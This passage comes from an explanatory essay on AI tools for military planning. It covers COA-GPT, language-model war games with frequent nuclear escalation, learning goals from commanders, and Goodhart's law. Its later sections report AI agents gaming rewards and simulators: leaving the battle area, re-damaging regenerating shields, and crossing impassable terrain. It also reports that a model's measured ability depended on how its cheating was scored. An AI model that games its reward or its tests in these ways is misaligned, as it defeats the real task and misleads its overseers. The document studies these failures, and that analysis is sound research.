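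Labeling the problem correctly is also not enough if the software ignores the label. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra and Kanhai (2026) built a small public benchmark that scores simulated courses of action with a synthetic quality measure and a checklist based on US Army doctrine. They found that their software stored each scenario's description but didn't use it when generating plans, and they fixed the fault. A user of a tool with the same fault could enter "counterinsurgency" and get a plan for a tank battle.

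### Who should write the reward

Zhang, Xu and colleagues at RAND built planning software for the US Air Force and trained agents on highly simplified missions against enemy air defences. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020), they warned that reward functions can change an agent's behaviour drastically and unexpectedly, and that designers must take care to capture risk and intent. Records of real missions were little help because there were very few and almost all had succeeded.

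Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) studied how to plan flights through enemy airspace in a later RAND report, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. They recommend that the Air Force train AI specialists who also have a deep understanding of mission planning. Someone without that knowledge may not recognise undesirable behaviour, and so be unable to write a reward that discourages it. They also found that AI typically did worse than traditional operations research on fixed, well-defined problems. They saw reinforcement learning as most useful for responding quickly to changing threats, with operators reviewing the plans.

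The advice about specialists matters more in irregular warfare, where undesirable behaviour is harder to recognise. A pilot can see that a route passes too close to a missile battery, but a reviewer needs to know the local shopkeepers, or at least to have worked in similar places, to see that a patrol schedule will frighten them into silence. The specialist for the market district would probably have to work with a civil affairs officer and someone from the local police, and the commander would still have to set v. They should watch what the trained agent does as well as read its score. An infantry sergeant with no knowledge of reinforcement learning could have watched a few episodes of AGAMOTTO's highest-scoring run and seen that the squad was not destroying anyone.

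## Stating success in words or learning it from commanders

A staff that does not want to write a reward by hand has two main alternatives. It can give a language model the mission and the commander's intent in ordinary prose, or it can have software infer the goal from commanders' past choices. Either way, the software still contains a definition of success, but nobody has to write it as a number.

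### How intent works between people

Suppose the brigade commander in the market district writes that traders should reach the market without paying the insurgents, so that the council and its police can run the district without foreign troops. A captain with orders to patrol the market road finds that a flood has washed away the bridge and traders now use a footpath upstream. He moves his patrol to the footpath without asking, because guarding an empty road would not help the traders.

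The commander's sentence helps him, but he also relies on much that she left out. He knows she would not want him to close the market, even though closing it would mean no traders were taxed. He knows she would accept fewer patrols if the local police joined every one, because she has said so at each briefing for a month. If he has misunderstood her, she will probably find out early, since officers customarily explain their plans back to the commander before carrying them out.

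Armies built up this shared background deliberately. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) trace command by intent to Helmuth von Moltke, a nineteenth-century Prussian field marshal who served when armies had grown too large for their communications. Moltke selected and trained officers so carefully that they could predict each other's actions without being in contact. The paper, which describes how the US Army might work in future, suggests that many current command habits serve the same purpose. Staffs repeat information, present it in several forms and rework ideas as a group, which builds understanding and trust. The paper warns that attempts to add technology often replace these habits.

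A language model gets the commander's sentence and whatever else the staff puts in the prompt. Its training text probably included more doctrine than the captain has read, and a current model could very likely work out that closing the market would defeat the purpose. But it lacks what the captain heard in the briefings. The staff can partly fill that gap by adding notes from the briefings and asking the model to explain its plan back. Its explanation is weaker evidence than the captain's, because a model can restate an intent fluently and then produce a plan that does not follow from it. A model may also start the next plan from the prompt alone, without earlier corrections that the captain would remember.

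### COA-GPT

The Army Research Laboratory tried this approach early. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model long since replaced by newer ones. They put everything it needed into the prompt instead of retraining it. The prompt included its role as a commander's assistant and a few lines of doctrine that named six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and finally seize an objective on the far side. The model also received the coordinates of the bridges and the position of every unit, including the enemy's.

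It replied with a named plan, a short explanation and one command for each of the 16 friendly units. A unit could either move to a point and fight anything on the way or attack a particular enemy unit. A program converted these commands into moves in TigerClaw, the StarCraft II scenario, and each unit followed its one command until the battle ended.

The prompt asked the model to explain why each plan was "acceptable", meaning that it balanced cost and risk against the advantage gained. The compound example expressed this trade-off as a number, v, but here the model made it without having to state one.

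The mission text gave the model three tasks but not their purpose, which was to let a larger force through. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could turn tasks into commands, which is easier than acting on intent. The human feedback also consisted of detailed orders about how to fight rather than intent. Every plan received the same two instructions. The first was to have both aviation units attack the enemy's aviation unit, and the second was to send the scout to one bridge and split most of the other units into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. The model followed these instructions, which is useful, but a commander who has to specify this much has already done a good part of the planning.

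Goecks and Waytowich then judged the plans by TigerClaw's numerical score, which earlier researchers had used to train reinforcement-learning agents. A plan gained 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed, in addition to the points for crossings and retreats. Seizing the objective, the last task in the mission text, earned no points in itself.

They generated five plans for each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times. Even without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than all the reinforcement-learning agents. With feedback, the best version came within 3.4 per cent of the score of a human expert, who played 15 games with a mouse and keyboard. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other AI methods while destroying about as many enemy units, so its extra points must have come from the bridges. That makes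 sense, because units with a fixed order to advance never retreat. A unit that crosses, destroys one enemy and is then destroyed still adds 10 points. A commander with no reserves might well have preferred a lower-scoring plan that lost fewer units.

Goecks and Waytowich attribute the losses to COA-GPT giving each unit only one order, while the human and the other agents could adjust throughout the battle. They are probably right, which makes the high score more impressive in one way. However, the enemy defended fixed positions, apart from one aircraft on a set patrol, and the researchers wanted a more realistic opponent in future work. COA-GPT's clearest advantage was speed. It produced a plan in seconds, while the best earlier agent had needed to train on 112,000 simulated battles and would have needed more training for a new map.

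Later designs give the language model a narrower role. Park and colleagues use it for mission analysis and test options with wargaming models. They criticize most earlier research for concentrating on AI techniques without working through the steps of doctrinal planning. Under this division, a staff can check the language model's analysis before basing a plan on it. The wargaming models still need a numerical scoring rule to determine which result is better. McDowell and colleagues envision officers changing that rule as they plan, for instance by giving more weight to holding an enemy asset or by forbidding aircraft to fly below a certain height. Neither paper reports a trial.

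### War games with a broadly worded goal

If nobody gives a language model a precise objective, its choices in a game offer some evidence of what it treats as success. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. Eight imaginary nations, all controlled by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each nation had a short description of its history and goals. Some nations wanted to change the world order, while others wanted to keep it. Every day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each.

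The researchers scored each action for escalation, from −2 for a conciliatory one to 60 for a nuclear one, and did not show the models the scores. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 did not use nuclear weapons in any scenario, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in roughly 0.2 per cent of their actions. No model became significantly less escalatory over the 14 days, although most of the increases were not statistically significant either. In some runs, the score rose by more than half in a single turn, with no pattern that the researchers could predict.

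Their most relevant finding for a planning tool is that all five models built up their forces, even though the simulation rewarded disarmament with gains elsewhere, such as in political stability. Rivera and colleagues speculate that the models equated military strength with security. If so, the models substituted their own proxy for a vague goal, much as Hitch's analysts adopted the first plausible payoff that came to mind.

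In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a longer and more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne assumed that the models would pursue the security of their state, perhaps with power or territory as proxies, but notes that this goal was not explicit in the code.

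Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and the mildest choice any model made, returning all forces to their starting positions, accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a time limit. Its median peak on the escalation scale was 175 in open-ended games, which corresponds to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline it was 900, which falls between threatening cities and giving a final warning. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Still, the objective for the market district also has a deadline, October, and a staff might not expect that word to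 change what a model recommends.

The 95 per cent figure needs some care because it appears to count every action at or above 450 on Payne's scale, and two of the options above 450 are threats. The game also moved some actions further up the scale at random to simulate accidents, which is how GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war after choosing a less severe action.

The rules and wording also favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a concession lost ground unless the opponent conceded more. The models did not see the numerical scale, but they saw the result of every earlier turn. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. One scenario included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne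 suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Both are possible, but a human player who wanted to win under these rules would not have conceded much either.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of game rules by using single questions. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and varied the country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most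 often when advising North Korea.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, but the two cannot be compared directly because these are per answer and Payne's are per game. If each of two players had a 10 per cent chance of choosing a nuclear option on every turn, independently of earlier turns, about 96 per cent of 15-turn games would include at least one such choice.

The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67 per cent. Three of the models gave a larger share of nuclear answers when the prompt included extra sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Commanders also disagree with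 each other and may change their minds, but few would do so because they were briefed in a different language.

### A game is not a staff process

None of these experiments resembles a brigade staff at work. The models in the two games acted as heads of government with nobody to overrule them, whereas a planning tool drafts options that a commander can reject. An intelligence officer, a lawyer and probably a civil affairs officer would also review a draft for the market district. Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format is not meant to reproduce real use, although they point out that planners do compare a fixed set of options. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. The games also measured how violent the models' choices were, not whether those choices served the mission, and in some wars the escalatory plan is the better one.

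The objection is strong against citing a war game as a forecast of how often a fielded tool would recommend a nuclear strike, but weaker against the finding that models fill gaps in a goal inconsistently. A human reviewer sees only the plans the tool puts forward, and Rivera and colleagues warn that busy officers may come to approve its advice with little thought. If the choice among sweeps, police posts and talks depends on the wording of a prompt, the reviewer cannot tell this from reading one draft.

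A staff could test with little effort whether a tool interprets a commander's intent consistently. They could run it ten times on the same statement of intent and ten more times on slightly reworded versions, then count how often the recommended plan changes. If "secure the district" produces sweeps in six runs and police posts in four, the statement doesn't define success clearly enough, and the commander needs to say more. If all 20 runs agree, the tool is consistent, but its interpretation may still be wrong.

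### Learning from a commander's choices

People can show a goal instead of explaining it. Suppose a colonel has spent a year choosing between large sweeps and small police posts in a series of valleys. Software could learn from her in three ways.

Imitation learning copies her decisions. A developer records each situation s together with the action a that the colonel took, and trains a policy π to make her recorded decisions as probable as possible:

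choose π to maximise log π(a₁|s₁) + log π(a₂|s₂) + … + log π(aₙ|sₙ)

With enough records, the software might learn that she builds posts where many traders pay the tax and orders sweeps where attacks are frequent. It doesn't need to represent her reasons, which makes the method simple but leaves the software with little basis for decisions in a valley unlike any she faced. Mistakes can also build up, because one odd decision by the software can lead to a situation she would never have got into, which her records don't cover.

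Researchers often use demonstrations only to make reinforcement learning easier. One of the agents that COA-GPT outscored practiced in an order based on a single human game, but points for bridges and destroyed units still defined success. Corbett's untested proposal to start AGAMOTTO from the squad leader's own plan would help in a similar way.

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover the goal behind the colonel's decisions by finding a reward under which her choices would have been the best available. For example, the reward could be the earlier score for the district, with a weight of w on the percentage fall in attacks and 1 − w on the percentage-point rise in untaxed traders. The table shows two of her decisions.

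| | Sweeps: fall in attacks, rise in untaxed traders | Police posts: fall in attacks, rise in untaxed traders | Her choice | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First valley | 40, 5 | 15, 25 | Posts | w is below 0.44 |
| Second valley | 30, 10 | 10, 16 | Sweeps | w is above 0.23 |

If w is the weight on attacks, sweeps in the first valley score 40w + 5(1 − w) and posts score 15w + 25(1 − w). The two scores are equal when w is 0.44, so a colonel who chose posts must have used a lower weight. Her choice in the second valley gives a lower limit in the same way. The software can now rank plans in a third valley, unless they would tie at a weight inside that range, such as 0.31. In that case, the software could prompt her for input. Tracking uncertainty about the objective in this way can serve as a safeguard.

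The calculation assumes that she cared only about these two quantities, that her forecasts matched the ones in the table, and that she chose well by her own standards. If she built posts in the first valley because her helicopters were under repair, that choice gives no basis for the upper limit. More data does not fully solve this, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything makes every choice equally good, so it fits any record. Potential-based shaping gives further examples, since no record of perfect decisions could show whether a reward had been shaped in that way.

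Learning from preferences asks people to judge instead of act. The developer shows officers two plans, or two simulated outcomes, and asks which is better. A common method gives each plan a utility U and assumes that

probability that an officer prefers plan B to plan A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(U_B − U_A))

If officers prefer the police posts to the sweeps three times out of four, the utility of the posts is higher by about 1.1, the natural logarithm of the 3-to-1 odds. Training adjusts the utilities, or a model that predicts them from a plan's features, to fit thousands of such choices. The tool can then score plans that no officer has seen. McDowell and colleagues envisage a similar method, in which staff give feedback on several courses of action to teach the software which features they prefer. Feedback to COA-GPT changed only the current plan, so the officer would have had to repeat it for the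 next mission.

Preference learning has a practical advantage over the other two methods, because officers can compare plans that nobody has carried out. But they are judging how good a plan looks without knowing how it would turn out, so they may overrate a confidently written, well-formatted plan with a familiar scheme of manoeuvre.

Most language models have already been trained on ratings from people who were not thinking about a military mission. The war games suggest that this training affects how models behave. In Rivera and colleagues' experiment, a version of GPT-4 without this training or training to follow instructions chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time, while the ordinary version never did. Payne suspects that the training also explains GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, since raters tend to favour diplomatic language, but he could not test this from outside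 OpenAI. A planning staff that gives such a model a written mission is therefore combining its own goal with preferences the model learned from other people.

### What past plans leave out

All three methods learn from people's decisions or opinions, and neither is a record of what would have worked. Suppose that headquarters ranked the colonel and her colleagues every quarter by the fall in attacks, and that she ordered sweeps in the second valley because her report was due. Inverse reinforcement learning would correctly find that she put a lot of weight on attacks. The planning tool would then use that weight as her view of success, although she may have thought the ranking foolish. A more accurate method would reproduce the bad metric more closely. An officer who spent ten years under such a ranking might also apply it when making preference comparisons.

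Adding results to the records is of limited help. The records show what happened after the sweeps in the second valley, but not what would have happened there with police posts instead. Sweeps can also look worse than they are, because colonels choose them for the more violent valleys. And deciding which records count as successes still requires a measure of success.

Commanders' choices can still be useful data. Experienced officers follow many rules that nobody writes in an order or a reward table, such as keeping armoured vehicles out of a crowded market, and software that copies them may learn these rules. An inferred weight can also be useful to the colonel. If the software reports that her decisions imply a weight between 0.23 and 0.44 on attacks, she can say whether she agrees. If she disagrees, the staff learns something about either the software or the ranking.

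### In the Moment

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its In the Moment programme in 2022 to study decisions on which trusted experts disagree. Its main example was battlefield triage. When there are more casualties than medics, two good medics may treat the casualties in a different order and neither is plainly wrong, so there is no correct answer to train on. The programme tries to identify attributes of the decision-makers whom people trust and to match the software to those attributes.

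*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) shows how such a match can work in triage. The researchers took attributes, such as risk aversion, from earlier work and interviews with triage experts, then wrote scenarios in which each possible answer reflects a high or low value of an attribute. A model told to be highly risk-averse passes if it picks the answer labelled that way. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses high and low settings for attributes that include fairness, adherence to protocol and continuing care (giving priority to patients the medic is already treating). It describes these settings to the model in prose, so a method meant to learn from people still relies on written instructions.

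A good result on such a test means that the model chose as a risk-averse medic would. The scenarios are not designed to measure whether those choices would save more casualties. For triage, it may be reasonable to test only whether the model matches experts, because the experts have treated real patients and often found out within hours whether they were right, so results have had some chance to shape their attributes.

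Matching a planning tool to the judgment of trusted colonels would be riskier. One colonel might accept more danger to her soldiers to protect residents, and another might be more patient about results. A tool that could be set to match either colonel would at least make that difference visible. But a colonel usually leaves before anyone knows whether her district stayed secure, so her reputation may rest on her reports instead of her results. Her successor would also inherit a tool set to her preferences unless someone reset it.

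## How optimising a poor measure goes wrong

A score is still a proxy for success whether a staff writes it by hand or software infers it from a colonel's decisions, and relying on a proxy can make it a worse measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control, which was the original form of Goodhart's law.

Goodhart's law concerns measures that worked until somebody relied on them. For example, the number of shops open after dark in the market district might track residents' sense of safety closely for a year, then stop doing so in the month that the brigade makes it a target. The law doesn't cover measures that were poor from the start. Counting the aircraft that merchant ships shot down was a poor test of their guns, and it gave the wrong answer without anyone optimising it.

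### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Mechanism | How the proxy and the goal come apart | Example in irregular warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks the luckiest errors | The software picks the village with the largest predicted fall in attacks, and part of that prediction is a mistake |
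| Extremal | Optimisation leads to conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds | Two raids a month disrupt the tax collectors, but ten turn residents against the brigade |
| Causal | Somebody changes the proxy without changing what made it informative | A commander orders all shops to stay open after dark |
| Adversarial | Other people exploit the measure for their own purposes | A trader reports a business rival as a tax collector, knowing that the tool ranks raids by the number of tips |

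In the causal example, shops stayed open because their owners felt safe. The order keeps them open whether or not anyone feels safe, so the count of open shops no longer indicates safety. This can happen even if the staff understood the original relationship correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a correct model of the wind to place windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind.

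The trader is exploiting a choice the brigade would have made anyway. In a "cobra effect", the authorities create the problem by offering a reward. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A brigade that paid for every rifle handed in might end up funding a workshop that made bad rifles.

### Searching through more plans

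The regressional mechanism is the mildest of the four, and Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid it with an inexact measure. Their simplest model is

score = true value + error

Suppose that the true values of possible plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors follow the same distribution, and all the values and errors are independent. The software generates some plans, scores them and recommends the one with the highest score. The average results are as follows.

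| Plans searched | Score of the recommended plan | True value of the recommended plan |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

In every row, half of the winning score is error, because true values and errors contribute equally to the spread of scores. A human staff that develops three courses of action will overestimate the top-scoring one by about 0.6, compared with about 2.3 for software that searches 1,000 plans.

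The larger search still finds a better plan, so the harm comes from believing the score. Suppose the commander thinks an operation justifies its casualties and effort only if it achieves at least 3 points. She would then approve an operation that scores 4.6 but really achieves 2.3.

The obvious correction is to halve every score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) remarks that regressional error looks like the easiest kind to beat for this reason, since Bayesian statistics supplies the correction. If the errors have a variance of σ², the best estimate of a plan's true value is

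score ÷ (1 + σ²)

The correction can also change the ranking of plans. Suppose the software predicts the effects of police posts well, with an error variance of 0.25, but predicts the effects of arming a village militia poorly, with an error variance of 4. A police-post plan that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1.6. A militia plan that scores 3 has an expected true value of only 0.6, yet an uncorrected tool would recommend it. To make the correction, the staff must know how large the tool's errors tend to be for each kind of plan, and few staffs in an irregular war will have enough past forecasts to check.

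The illustration also assumes independent errors. If the 1,000 plans are small variations on five ideas, the software has searched less widely than it seems, and the overestimate will be smaller. But if the simulation overrates sweeps in general, sweeps will fill the top of the list.

The assumption that errors follow a bell curve matters even more. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model and finds that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. But suppose the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. Among the highest-scoring options, a higher score then tends to go with a lower true value. Planning software could plausibly have such errors. Most forecasts might be slightly off, while a few are wildly wrong because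 someone typed an extra zero or the map shows a road that does not exist.

### Going beyond past experience

In the extremal mechanism, more optimisation can make the true result worse without any random error. As a second illustration, let x be the number of raids per month, which the tool uses as its proxy, and suppose that

true value = 4x − 0.5x²

Each raid removes some tax collectors, but the harm to residents grows faster than the number of raids.

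| Raids per month (the proxy) | True value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 |

The proxy and the true value rise together up to four raids. A brigade that had tried zero, one, two and three raids in different months would have seen true values of 0, 3.5, 6 and 7.5. The correlation between raids and true value over those months is 0.98, which most analysts would consider strong. A straight line fitted to the same four months forecasts a value of 25.5 for ten raids, but the true value is −10.

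Each extra raid achieved less than the one before (3.5, then 2.5, then 1.5), but real results would vary for many other reasons, so even a careful analyst would probably not see this pattern in four months of data. Halving the forecast of 25.5 would not help much either, because the result would still strongly favour a harmful plan. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

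An officer who has never seen more than three raids in a month may not think of ordering ten, but software that is allowed to reassign every helicopter will evaluate ten along with every other number.

### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a strict test for whether a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

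proxy reward of π′ > proxy reward of π, but true reward of π′ < true reward of π

A proxy reward is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher expected total proxy reward never lowers the expected total true reward.

The paper's first example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The same numbers apply to a brigade that can secure any combination of villages A, B and C.

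| True values of A, B and C | Proxy values of A, B and C | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers A alone to B and C together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers A and B together to C alone |

Roughly, a proxy can leave things out if together they matter no more than the least important thing it includes. This condition is hard to meet in the market district, where a score based on attacks and road checkpoints omits the court, residents' trust in the police and the coming council election. Together, these probably matter more than a checkpoint.

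If software can choose any policy, including ones that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. Suppose, for example, that the proxy and the true reward both give the best plan 10 points and the worst plan 0, but a third plan is truly worth 6 and has a proxy score of 4. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the best and worst plans has an expected value of 5 on both scales, so the proxy ranks the coin toss above the third plan, while the true reward ranks it below. However small the disagreement about the third plan, some weighted coin toss will have an expected value between its two scores and produce the same conflict. Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the software is limited to policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or to ones that are nearly free of randomness.

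A planning staff usually compares a short list of finished plans, and no commander would choose at random between the best and the worst. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy exists, though it may not rank them exactly as the true reward does. This result is of limited help, because the staff would still have to find that proxy without knowing how the plans truly rank. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing technical condition to the theorem, then extends the theory to agents that plan using a flawed model of the world, as any tool that wargames a district does. For these agents, there is a counterpart to the impossibility result but not to the guarantee for finite sets.

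The test's main weakness is its strictness, because a proxy fails if it puts a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no training process would ever come across them. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition that compares the optimised policy with an ordinary one. In its traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, and reward hacking occurs when software that maximises average speed does worse on the true reward than typical human drivers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's. A brigade could use a similar standard by asking whether the tool's plan would turn out worse than the one its staff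 would have written. That question seems more useful to a commander, though answering it still requires some way to judge the true result.

Skalse and colleagues also think that reward functions software learns from people are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

### Objectives that leave something out

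*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more specific mistake, an objective that includes only some of the things people value. In the paper's model, every valued feature draws on a shared, limited resource, and more of each feature is always better. The software keeps increasing the features in its objective. If it eventually settles, the omitted features will be at their lowest possible level, because any resource still supporting them could have been used to raise the score.

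The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The website has four valued features, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The true value is the sum of the four features themselves. The table applies these rules to the district, with an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each feature. The proxy counts only open roads and attacks prevented.

| Stage | Open roads | Attacks prevented | Fair court | Trust in police | Proxy | True value |
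|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Final | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the true value, because the brigade had neglected the roads. A commander who reviewed the tool at the balanced stage would have good reason to trust it. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by about 0.1 while lowering the true value by nearly 2.

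Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted features can fall far enough and gains in one feature cannot keep compensating for losses in another. Skalse and colleagues summarise the assumptions as diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs. Both are realistic for a brigade, since the hundredth checkpoint adds little to road security and takes guards away from other tasks.

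### Stopping early

In both the raids example and the four-feature example, the true value rises before it falls, so software that stopped at the right moment would do well. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often this happens. They generated small artificial problems, such as finding a route across a grid, and gave each one a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts. They then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell.

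A staff's proxy may be more or less likely to fail than this one-in-five figure suggests. The researchers counted any drop, however small, and made their proxies by mixing in random rewards. A staff chooses its proxy with some thought, which should help. But staffs tend to leave out whatever is hardest to measure, and random mixing does not reproduce that bias.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically, representing the possible policies as points in a many-sided solid and each reward as a direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction almost always increases both rewards at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only move along it. The direction along that face that increases the proxy fastest may reduce the true reward. In the district, the brigade might reach such a face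 when it runs out of spare soldiers and can open another checkpoint only by closing a police post.

The paper uses this geometry to derive a stopping method that provably avoids the fall in performance on the true goal. The proxy keeps rising the whole time, so a planner cannot tell from its value alone when to stop. The staff would need other information about how far the proxy might be from the true goal, since they use the software because they don't already know the right number of raids a month.

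### How well the theory fits military planning

| Result | Assumption | Would a brigade's planning tool meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues | Software can choose any policy | Roughly, if an agent learns in a simulator; not if a staff compares a few finished plans |
| Skalse and colleagues | Rewards depend only on the current situation and action | Often in a simulator; less so in a district where residents remember last year's raids |
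| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Valued features compete for a limited resource | Yes, for soldiers, helicopters and the commander's time |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Software optimises until it can go no further | Not usually, since a plan covers a few weeks and a fixed force |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Researchers can calculate the true reward to check their results | No |

The assumption of a shared resource fits best, which makes omitted features the most convincing of the three worries. The theorems also assume that nobody changes the world in response to the software's choices. Insurgents do, so the theory leaves out the adversarial mechanism and in that respect probably understates the risk.

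### Agents that found a way round the fight

A case close to military planning comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each friendly unit. In an account collected by Dharna and colleagues, the researcher Jakob Foerster recalls that rewards rose during the first experiments, and his team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the team watched the battles, they saw the units leaving the area where the agents could control them. StarCraft II's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought for them.

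The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues classify the case as a flaw in the environment, not the objective, because the researchers did want the agents to win. A planning staff could define success perfectly and still get a useless plan if the simulator contained a mistake.

An earlier reward for the same set of battles gave points for damaging enemy units or their shields, but some shields grow back. The agents learned to let the enemy recover and then damage the shields again instead of destroying the unit. This flaw resembles the one in the reward for movement, which may have kept AGAMOTTO's squad from fighting.

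Army researchers met a similar problem when they trained agents to command forces in TigerClaw, the scenario about crossing a dry riverbed. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) report that an agent in their early experiments exploited a fault that let armoured vehicles cross impassable terrain. They write that researchers often discover such behaviour only when they carefully examine the agent after training.

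The more plans the software searches, the more likely it is to recommend one that exploits an error in the simulator. Suppose one plan in 100 sends vehicles over ground they cannot cross, and the simulator scores it above every feasible plan. Software that tries ten plans has about a 10 per cent chance of recommending an impossible one. With 100 plans the chance is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is close to certain.

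The same study also includes a case where a simple reward worked well. Goecks and colleagues trained an agent on 212,000 battles in OpSim, a military simulator, with points for damage to each side and a small penalty for distance from the goal. In 100 test battles, the agent lost an average of 0.4 units and destroyed 8.4, while a rule-based commander designed by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The agent fought with its most lethal armoured units and kept vulnerable ones out of the way, which seems like good tactics. A simple proxy can therefore work well when it is close to the mission and the simulator is accurate enough. Goecks and colleagues still worried that such agents will sacrifice units for a higher final reward. They penalised losses, but found it hard to balance that penalty against the other goals.

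Simulators learned from data may have stranger faults. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that practised the video game Doom inside a neural network trained to imitate the game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, which would not have worked in the real game. A simulated district learned from patrol reports could have similar faults, particularly in places where few patrols had been.

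Software can detect some reward hacking. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built detectors that found 81.7 per cent of the cases in an expert-labelled set, and 78.4 per cent of the alarms were correct. The tests used games and other simple environments, some of which the researchers had built to provoke reward hacking. Some of the detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, which a brigade usually cannot measure.

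### When cheating changes the measurement

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes adversarial effects as unlikely in the language models it studied, because they were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy actively, but warns that later models might be. By June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found that its estimate of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the model's cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

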